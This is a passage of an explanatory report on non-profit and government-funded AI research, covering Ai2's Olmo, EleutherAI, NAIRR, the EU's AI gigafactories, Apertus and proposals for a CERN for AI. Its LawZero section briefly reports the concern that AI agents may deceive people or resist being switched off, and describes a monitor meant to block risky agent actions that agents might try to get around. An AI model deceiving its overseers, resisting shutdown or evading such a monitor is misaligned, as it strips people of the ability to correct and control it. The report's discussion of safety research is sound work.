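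The table gives Ai2's own results for models of similar size, as percentages. LLM360, led by a university in Abu Dhabi, also publishes its data and code. Alibaba and Google publish only the weights of their models in the table.

| Model | Contest maths (AIME 2025) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Following precise instructions (IFBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think (Ai2) | 78.1 | 57.5 | 83.3 | 68.1 |
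| K2-V2 70B (LLM360) | 70.3 | 64.0 | 78.4 | 57.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) | 70.9 | 67.3 | 90.2 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B (Alibaba) | 78.8 | 67.4 | 84.8 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 22.9 | 45.0 | 39.0 | 31.3 |

Olmo roughly matches Alibaba's models in maths, trails them in science, and leads on a test of following instructions that Ai2 researchers wrote. Ai2 trained Olmo on about a sixth as much text as Alibaba used. Gemma did much worse, partly because it doesn't reason step by step before it answers.

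Olmo was well behind the best models of any size. LLMBase's *ai2 Models* lists its score on the science test as 59.1%, measured separately by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight and closed models scored about 85% that autumn. Lambert, who helped build Olmo, describes it as "far from the frontier in performance", even among models of its size. In 2026 he thought fully open methods for the later stages of training were falling further behind.

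Ai2 lost several leaders that spring. Ali Farhadi, its chief executive, stepped down in March because he wanted to work on the largest models. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether such work was the best use of donors' money. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Farhadi for its superintelligence team, along with Ai2's former chief operating officer and two senior researchers, as GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported. One of the researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi, had been co-leading Olmo. Lambert left later in the year.

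Money was part of the reason. Allen left instructions for a new foundation, the Fund for Science and Technology, which has $3.1 billion and now gives Ai2 most of its support. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its general annual support with funding for individual projects that Ai2 proposes, and that it prefers practical uses of AI to building open models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that its strategy was still being developed. If GeekWire's sources are right, Ai2 had the same difficulty as OpenAI's founders in 2017, when donors would pay for research but not for open-ended competition. Ai2 chose to stay small and non-profit, and some of its staff left for a company that could afford to compete.

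Ai2 has kept going. Its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said on Ai2's website in May that a non-profit can work for years on problems with no short-term return. The new computing cluster went into service that month, and one of the original Olmo researchers came back. In August Ai2 reported more than 50 million downloads of its models and datasets since spring 2024, according to AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*. On 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. A day later it released a research assistant with 4 billion parameters, which Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes. These models are tiny compared with Kimi K3 and are meant for people who want to study how models work. Ai2 has also published new software for training much larger ones.

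### Why researchers want the training data

Scientists often can't explain a model's behaviour without its training data, though people who only want to use the model have little need for that data.

Yuan He, then at Oxford, and colleagues studied why a model may recognise a fact stated one way round but miss it when the statement is reversed. For example, it might confirm that a famous actor's mother is a certain woman, but not that the woman's son is the actor. With Olmo, they could count how often each name occurred in the training text, and they found that the model does better when the more common name comes first. Nobody could have run this test on GPT-4, or on an open-weight model whose training text is secret.

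Secret training data can also ruin an experiment without anyone noticing. Some researchers found that rewarding a model for random answers improved its maths scores about as much as rewarding it for correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues say a likely explanation is that the developer's secret training data already contained the test questions. To rule this out, Ai2 checked its own maths and programming exercises against all of its model's training data and removed the overlaps.

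Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in 2026, and none included the complete data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). The main releases that do include one have come from non-profits, universities and a public project in Switzerland.

### EleutherAI

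EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had just decided to keep private. They first assembled the Pile, an 886-gigabyte collection of training text, and then released a series of models. The largest, released in February 2022, had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. The models never caught up with the best closed ones, but start-ups built on them, and for a while they were the largest open models of their kind.

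In 2023 the group became a non-profit institute, with backing from companies including Hugging Face. It decided that enough others were now releasing large models, so it moved to studying how models work and how to make them safer. That year it released Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data, with many copies saved during training. Ai2 presents Olmicro as Pythia's successor because language models have changed so much since 2023.

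Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic and others trained models on the Pile, so volunteers had in effect done free work for some of the richest companies in the world. In 2024 journalists discovered that it contained subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos, which angered the videos' creators. The journalists could find this out only because EleutherAI had published the data, and it would have been much harder to discover if a company had kept a similar collection secret. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners published a replacement, the Common Pile, which contains only text whose licences allow this use. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of that size.

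EleutherAI has also used its control over training data for safety. With Britain's AI Security Institute, it removed text about biological weapons from a model's training data. The model performed about as well on other tasks, and it was much harder for an attacker to teach it the dangerous material afterwards. This matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can remove safeguards that the developer added at the end of training. The protection is incomplete because the model can still use dangerous information that someone includes in a question.

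### LawZero

In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who had stayed in academia, started LawZero, a non-profit for AI safety. It had about $30 million from donors including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt's science foundation.

Bengio worries about agents, AI systems that take actions to pursue goals, because they may deceive people or resist being switched off to achieve those goals. LawZero's alternative, which he calls Scientist AI, would have no goals of its own and would only explain observations and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It could also act as a safeguard on other AI systems. If a company's agent proposed to delete a database, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the company's software would block the action if the chance was above, say, one in a thousand.

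LawZero's guard should be tested on whether it gives accurate probabilities when agents are looking for ways around it, not on its place in a chatbot ranking. Bengio has said that the guard must be at least as clever as the agent, so LawZero can't entirely avoid the cost of frontier development. It planned to start from open-weight models that others had trained, which saves a great deal of money but leaves it dependent on companies that may stop releasing them. LawZero's first $30 million is roughly what Ai2 will receive each year from its $152 million award.

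### Computing on loan from companies

All these laboratories want to be independent of the companies, and all of them rely on companies for something.

| Who receives it | From whom | What |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Google | Free use of its AI chips |
| EleutherAI | CoreWeave, a cloud company | Clusters of Nvidia chips, from 2021 |
| Ai2 | Nvidia | $77 million of the $152 million award |
| Ai2 | Google | About $5 million and $1.8 million of cloud credits |
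| LawZero | Makers of open-weight models | Models to build on |

The remaining $75 million of Ai2's award comes from the US National Science Foundation. Nvidia makes its money from chips, so it has no obvious reason to want Olmo to stay weak. Google sells its own models, and its grant to Ai2 is for climate research. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Ai2 will turn a Google weather model into a free tool for projecting the climate five to 50 years ahead, and will publish the training code. The public gains from this, but Google picked a subject that doesn't threaten its business, and it seems very unlikely to pay Ai2 to build a free competitor to Gemini.

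Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* argues that open models can stay near the frontier for long only if a group of companies funds them jointly. Many companies use such models without wanting to make them, so they have a reason to share the cost. A consortium might well work, but the companies funding it would also expect to decide what it builds.

### Whether safety researchers should leave the companies

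In October 2026 Bengio called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. One argument for leaving is that they have little power there. A company decides what to release whether or not its researchers agree, and OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers. Another argument is that their work may help sell the companies' products. Strauss and colleagues note that research on making models follow instructions helped bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence.

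Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made the case for "going in" when he joined OpenAI in June. He argued that the public can't see many of the decisions companies make, that those decisions will matter more than most people realise, and that nobody can understand the newest systems from outside. Both men have a stake in the question, since Bengio founded a laboratory that might hire people who leave, and Ball was explaining his own new job.

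The effect of a safety researcher's resignation depends largely on who replaces them. If the company hires somebody just as careful, its models are no less safe and the public gains an independent expert. If it leaves the post empty, or fills it with somebody who raises fewer objections, its models get more dangerous. A single resignation will often leave the models no less safe, while a hundred at once would probably make them more dangerous, though they would also harm the company far more. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, and the board gave way within days. Safety researchers are a small minority and couldn't do that alone, and once they resign they can no longer use the threat of leaving.

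The places researchers could go if they left a company like OpenAI are small. At $500,000 a year for each researcher, including some compute, $30 million would pay for 20 people for three years. Researchers who leave also lose access to unreleased models and to records of how customers use the released ones, and few outside laboratories can offer a substitute. The access rules that Strauss and colleagues propose would reduce this loss, because an accredited university researcher could study some of the same evidence as one at OpenAI.

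## Government-funded and public-private AI research

Governments can spend far more than the donors behind small non-profit laboratories. Ai2's $152 million award would cover about 3% of the cost of one of the AI data centres that the European Union wants to build. Arrow argued in 1962 that research needed government money. So far, governments have given researchers access to computers and paid for models that anyone can download. Some people want them to build a joint laboratory, as European countries did for particle physics at CERN, near Geneva. Companies take part in most of these schemes as donors, builders, suppliers or customers.

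### Lending computers in the United States

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers free computing time, datasets, models and training. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024. NSF selects research proposals by competition and gives each winner a fixed amount of time on a government supercomputer or a company's cloud. NSF counts more than 25 partners from outside government, including large technology companies and non-profits.

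In January 2023 a government task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years for NAIRR. Congress has not passed a law establishing it, though senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. NSF instead pooled mostly existing machines and added contributions from companies. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre in San Diego, which will run a single website for applicants and help them use the resources they receive (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The award averages $7 million a year, enough to pay for staff but not for many chips.

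Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2024 that the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot had about as much computing power as 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta was then planning to buy more than 350,000. Almost 90% of the pilot's capacity came from one machine, Summit, which its owners planned to shut down that October. The pilot's total computing time might have been enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4, and no single project could use all of it.

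Company gifts are useful but small. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, gave a million hours of H100 chip time. That equals 114 chips running for a year, and is less than the 1.4 million hours Ai2 used for the final training run of its main Olmo 3 model.

Ellen Zegura, the acting head of NSF's computing directorate, said that the agency "will be priced out of" the most powerful systems, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wants researchers to be within "shooting distance", so that they can test an idea on a small model and then try it on a large one. This aim is sensible, but meeting it takes more and more compute. Training compute is still doubling about every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). At that rate, a public cluster that can train a model a tenth the size of the largest could, a year later, train one only about a fiftieth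 the size of the largest.

NSF is also trying to get others to pay for computing. Its new $100 million programme will support up to ten regional hubs. States, universities, foundations and companies will supply the computers, and NSF will pay for coordination and training.

### Europe's factories and gigafactories

The European Union (EU) has gone further, at least on paper. It already has 19 "AI factories", public supercomputers with staff who help researchers and small companies use them. EuroHPC JU, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, puts the investment at €2.6 billion. The most powerful of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, has the computing power of about 24,000 H100s.

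The planned "gigafactories" would be at least three times as large, and companies would own most of them. A consortium would raise the money, build the site and run it. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the public side promises to buy some of the computing time, for perhaps five years, at a price set in advance. The EU's share can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the member countries involved must at least match it.

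Suppose a site costs €4.5 billion, of which €3 billion is for computing equipment. The EU can promise up to €510 million. If the host country promises the same, public customers will cover about 23% of the cost of building the site. The consortium must first raise the full €4.5 billion, and also pay for electricity and staff.

| For each site | Medium sites (4 planned) | Large sites (3 planned) |
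|---|---|---|
| Chips at first, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money already committed | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, if the next budget allows | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

In their first phase, the seven sites together would have the computing power of at least 220,000 H100s, less than two-thirds of the number Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Fully expanded, they would have the equivalent of at least 600,000.

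By early December 2026 the EU had not chosen any builders for its AI gigafactories. It announced the plan in February 2025 and at one point expected to pick the winners that year, but opened the competition only on 30 July 2026. It then moved the November deadline for large sites to 3 December because no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In early November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) still gave 3 December, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives 30 December. Bidders for medium sites have until February 2027 because some countries still have to pass their budgets. Construction may take 18 months after the contracts, so the first site is unlikely to open before 2028.

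The Czech business daily e15 reports in *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne* that planned public support for AI gigafactories has also fallen, from €20 billion to €10 billion. Only €1 billion of the EU's part is certain, and the remaining €4 billion depends on a budget that member countries haven't agreed on.

The Commission had expected four or five candidates for its AI gigafactories and received 77 proposals, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). But Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports, citing anonymous sources, that bidders now doubt that enough European companies want to rent computers to train their own models. The doubt is reasonable, since a company that can download Kimi K3.1 Pro has little need to train a model from scratch, though it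 may still want to rent chips to run one.

### Models built with public money

A government can also pay for the model itself. In September 2025, the Swiss public universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code, copies of the model saved during training, and the means to reconstruct the training data. Anyone may use the model, including commercially.

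The developers trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. They removed material from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, including material collected before the owners objected. They also adjusted the training to keep the model from memorizing passages. A language model normally learns by predicting each next word in a text and correcting its errors. Apertus skipped the correction for a few words scattered through the text, which left gaps in what it learned of each passage.

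The larger version of Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer that Swiss scientists also use for other research. Ai2 used less than a quarter as many for its final Olmo 3 run. The wider Swiss programme had about 20 million francs in cash plus computing time. Apertus performed about as well as Meta's Llama models from 2024, so it was well behind the best models when it came out.

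The company Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 volunteer researchers to build BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022. The French state gave them computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris. The model took 117 days to train, could write in 46 languages and had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights private for two years, but anyone could download BLOOM's under a licence that banned some harmful uses. Smaller open-weight models outperformed BLOOM within a year.

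These projects come closer to what OpenAI promised in 2015 than anything OpenAI has done since GPT-2. They also show the limits of one-off funding, because a model loses most of its value within a year or two unless somebody funds a successor. The EU's OpenEuroLLM project, which began in 2025, divides a budget of €37.4 million among about 20 universities, companies and computing centres.

### A CERN for AI

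Supporters of a joint international laboratory usually take CERN as their model. Its 25 member countries each have one vote on its council and pay roughly in proportion to their national income. Its founding treaty of 1953 rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results. CERN gave away the software of the World Wide Web in 1993, which is probably the best example of a public laboratory spreading a technology that a company might have kept to itself.

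The proposals for AI share the name but disagree on whether the laboratory should publish its work and who should belong to it.

| Proposal | What it would do | Secrecy | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, a German non-profit, 2023 | Run a shared centre with 100,000 AI chips to train open models | Publishes its models | The EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, at first |
| Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, 2025 | Build trustworthy AI in Europe and reduce dependence on American companies | More security for riskier research | EU countries and close partners |
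| Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, 2023 | Be the only laboratory in the world allowed to develop advanced AI | Highly secure | Countries that agree to ban such work elsewhere |

LAION's plan addresses concentration by giving everyone access to the models. The objections to open publication therefore apply to it, including Bostrom's worry that sharing reduces the lead a front-runner could use to work on safety. The plan would also add another competitor to the AI race.

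Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis want to end the race, and their laboratory would share the benefits among its members but not the methods. If it worked, nobody would have to skip safety tests to keep up with a rival. But it would be a far more complete monopoly than the one OpenAI's founders feared from Google. Its members would need a way to check its managers with no competitor to turn to, and one powerful country that stayed outside could undo the ban.

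Voting is another problem. Under CERN's rule, a country that pays a fifth of the budget can lose to countries that pay almost nothing, which the United States would be unlikely to accept for advanced AI. Researchers at Forethought, a British institute, suggested in 2025 that such a project could borrow from Intelsat, the consortium formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its members voted in proportion to their investment, so the United States began with 61% of the votes. That arrangement might bring in the United States, which has the most AI companies, but it would let that one country decide almost everything.

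CERN also had an easier task than a joint AI laboratory would. No company was competing to sell particle physics, so members lost nothing by publishing. CERN's main accelerator has run since 2008, while AI chips start to become outdated after three or four years, so a joint AI laboratory would have to buy new ones several times a decade.

In 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the EU's AI gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI", but the comparison is loose because the gigafactories will sell computing time and their customers will keep what they learn. The Commission's RAISE programme, which began as a €107 million pilot in November 2025, is a closer match because it pools scientists, data and computers, but it focuses on using AI in science and does not try to build a frontier model.

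### Who decides and who benefits

| | Who decides | Who gets the knowledge | Who can use the results | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | NSF chooses the projects; each company chooses what it gives | Anyone, when researchers publish | American researchers, teachers and students, for the computers | No owner; partner companies may gain customers |
| EU gigafactories | The consortium, though a public body must approve changes of ownership or purpose | Each customer keeps its own | Paying customers, and public-interest users through the public share | The consortium's owners and the chip makers |
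| Apertus | The two universities and the computing centre | Anyone | Anyone with suitable hardware | No owner; other companies may sell services based on it |
| An open CERN for AI | Member governments | Anyone | Anyone with suitable hardware | No owner; suppliers earn from building it |
| A secret CERN for AI | Member governments | The laboratory's staff | Members, for whatever it judges safe to release | Members share the benefits |

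Public ownership of AI research doesn't determine who has access to the results. Advocates of a secret laboratory and the developers of Apertus both want government funding, but they differ more on openness than OpenAI and Moonshot do.

### Budgets against a company's spending

Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion and say it spent about $8 billion more than that, for a total of roughly $21 billion. Part of that went on running its models for customers rather than on research. The last column shows roughly how long OpenAI took to spend as much as each programme's total.

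| Programme | Budget | OpenAI's spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million over five years | 15 hours |
| Swiss AI programme, cash only | 20 million francs | 10 hours |
| NAIRR, as the task force proposed it | $2.6 billion over six years | Six weeks |
| EU gigafactories, firm public money | At least €2 billion | Six weeks |
| EU AI factories | €2.6 billion | Seven weeks |
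| CERN itself, for comparison | Over 1 billion francs a year | About three weeks |
| CERN for AI, Centre for Future Generations | €30 billion to €35 billion over three years | More than a year and a half |

Only the last proposal would give a public laboratory a budget comparable to a frontier company's, at about half of OpenAI's 2025 spending each year for three years. OpenAI has since raised much more money. The other programmes can't compete at the frontier, and should be judged by whether they help people whom companies neglect.

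### What companies get out of it

Nvidia promised $30 million of technology to the NAIRR pilot over two years, according to NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. The $15 million for each year equaled about two hours of Nvidia's revenue at the time. Nvidia benefits because graduate students learn to program its chips, and many will ask for the same chips in their next jobs. Microsoft sought a similar benefit in 2016, when it offered OpenAI cheap computing in exchange for publicity.

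The usual reply is that both sides gain, NSF picks the projects, and no single one of the more than 25 partners can steer the programme. This is mostly convincing, but companies still influence the research through the form of their gifts. OpenAI, for example, contributed credit for its own models, including up to $1 million for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. Researchers can't use that credit to study how a model changes during training. Cash paid into a common pool would let researchers choose their tools, though companies would probably give less.

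Public money for the gigafactories may strengthen the firms it was meant to counterbalance. The EU signed letters of intent with the American chip makers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the sites. In the example above, companies like these would probably receive most of the €3 billion for computing equipment, about three times what the public customers pay.

The large American cloud companies may also become the biggest customers. The tender allows them to rent large blocks of capacity and resell it, and the services they sell may fall outside the rules that keep data and operations under European control. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the only buyers big enough to make a site profitable probably include the companies whose dominance the plan is meant to reduce. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry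 association, asked the EU in March to exclude any consortium in which the large American cloud companies hold a dominant position. Its members would like that capacity for themselves.

The tender partly accommodated them. A European-controlled organisation must lead each consortium, and the public governance body must approve any foreign customer's contract that might threaten European interests. Bidders must also plan to bring in more European customers and have a European software system running within four years of opening. These conditions are substantive, but they may be hard to enforce if the site needs revenue from its American customers to pay its debts.

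The payment method protects taxpayers better than a grant would, because governments pay only for computing time that the site delivers, and a consortium that never builds gets nothing. The risk is the fixed price. If governments agreed to rent 10,000 chips around the clock for five years at €2 per chip per hour, they would pay about €175 million a year. If the market price then fell to €1, they would overpay by about €88 million a year, and the consortium's owners would keep the difference. If chips became scarcer and the market price rose, governments would pay less than the market price. Marciniak warns that public guarantees can leave households with the losses while the gains stay concentrated. Here, that would happen only if the price fell.

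### Slowness and secrecy

NSF took more than three and a half years to get from the task force's report to an operations centre. The gigafactory plan will be two years old before anyone wins a contract. If compute for the largest models kept doubling every five months, it grew about 20-fold between the Commission's announcement in February 2025 and December 2026, so a site that seemed enormous in early 2025 may be ordinary by the time it opens.

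Public bodies can sometimes work quickly. The French state and Hugging Face's volunteers produced BLOOM in a little over a year, and the Swiss produced Apertus in less than two. Both groups used a supercomputer that already existed or was nearly ready, and neither needed the agreement of several parliaments. Delays in public projects come mostly from negotiating who will pay for new buildings.

Public money can also disappear for political reasons. NSF lost more than 500 employees in 2025, FedScoop reports, and its funding for ACCESS, an older programme that shares university supercomputers, runs out in 2027. Elections can affect researchers who depend on the government much as Musk's changes of mind affected OpenAI in 2017.

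States may also want military results. The EU's tender allows gigafactories to support work with both civilian and military uses, though it doesn't require them to handle classified data. In the United States, the new NAIRR centre will support the Genesis Mission, a White House programme led by the Department of Energy, which is also responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NAIRR's own research remains open because its academic users can still publish, but no treaty like CERN's stops a later government from changing the terms. A written ban on military work would be the strongest protection, but countries that see AI as a weapon are the least likely to sign one.

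### Keeping funders at a distance

Bodies that companies help to fund have tried several ways of limiting the companies' influence. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop guidance on responsible AI, and Apple joined the next year. According to Leibowicz's *Regulating Reality* (2025), its companies make charitable donations, non-profit partners pay nothing, and the board balances company representatives with people from public-interest groups. It now has more than 120 partners, most of them civil-society organisations, and a growing share of its money comes from philanthropy.

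These rules prevent a company from buying votes, but they don't oblige it to follow the partnership's advice. The guidance on AI-generated images and video, for instance, is voluntary. The digital-rights group Access Now left in 2020 because it had seen no sign that membership changed what the companies did. Leibowicz, who worked on these projects, treats the tension with industry as normal for such bodies and worth studying. That is a fair view of a discussion forum, but it would be a poor defence of an organisation that tests products.

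The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has a stronger arrangement. Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have each paid about half of its core budget, and independent scientists choose and review the studies. When companies disputed research that linked fine soot to early deaths, the institute had other scientists reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the finding. The design works because neither funder can withdraw its money without the other noticing, and sponsors have no say over the results. A body that tests AI models could copy it, and NAIRR could adopt its rule that donors give to the programme as a whole.

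### Did public money reach new people?

The best American evidence is about access. NAIRR supported about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts 6,000 students by that point. NSF says the work would otherwise have been "difficult or impossible" for many teams. This is plausible, but NSF is judging its own programme, and it hasn't shown what similar researchers did without the help. Reaching all 50 states is also weak evidence of broad access, since supporting one team at the richest university in each state would be enough.

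ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions, so many of them must be outside the elite universities. It has reached this many partly because it approves small first requests quickly. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* still asks whether the new national programmes will reach poorly funded institutions, and whether researchers there know how to use them. NSF calls access to AI infrastructure "highly uneven".

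NSF must have had applicants who narrowly won computing time and others who narrowly missed it, and comparing the two groups could settle much of this. If the winners published more, or moved into subjects they couldn't otherwise have studied, the programme made a difference. Williams made a similar comparison, using a near-accident of timing, to measure the effect of Celera's control over genes.

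Language coverage is the clearest example of public projects serving people whom companies had neglected. BLOOM was the first model with more than 100 billion parameters for most of the languages it covers. Apertus includes Romansh, which has roughly 60,000 speakers in Switzerland, too few to interest a company looking for customers. In its developers' tests, Apertus translated from German into Romansh better than a Llama model of the same size, though the tests did not measure how many Romansh speakers use Apertus.

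There is less evidence about Europe's computing programmes. The AI factories offer small companies free help, but the number of factories doesn't show whether those companies would have managed without them. The gigafactories have no users yet, and the joint laboratories are only proposals.
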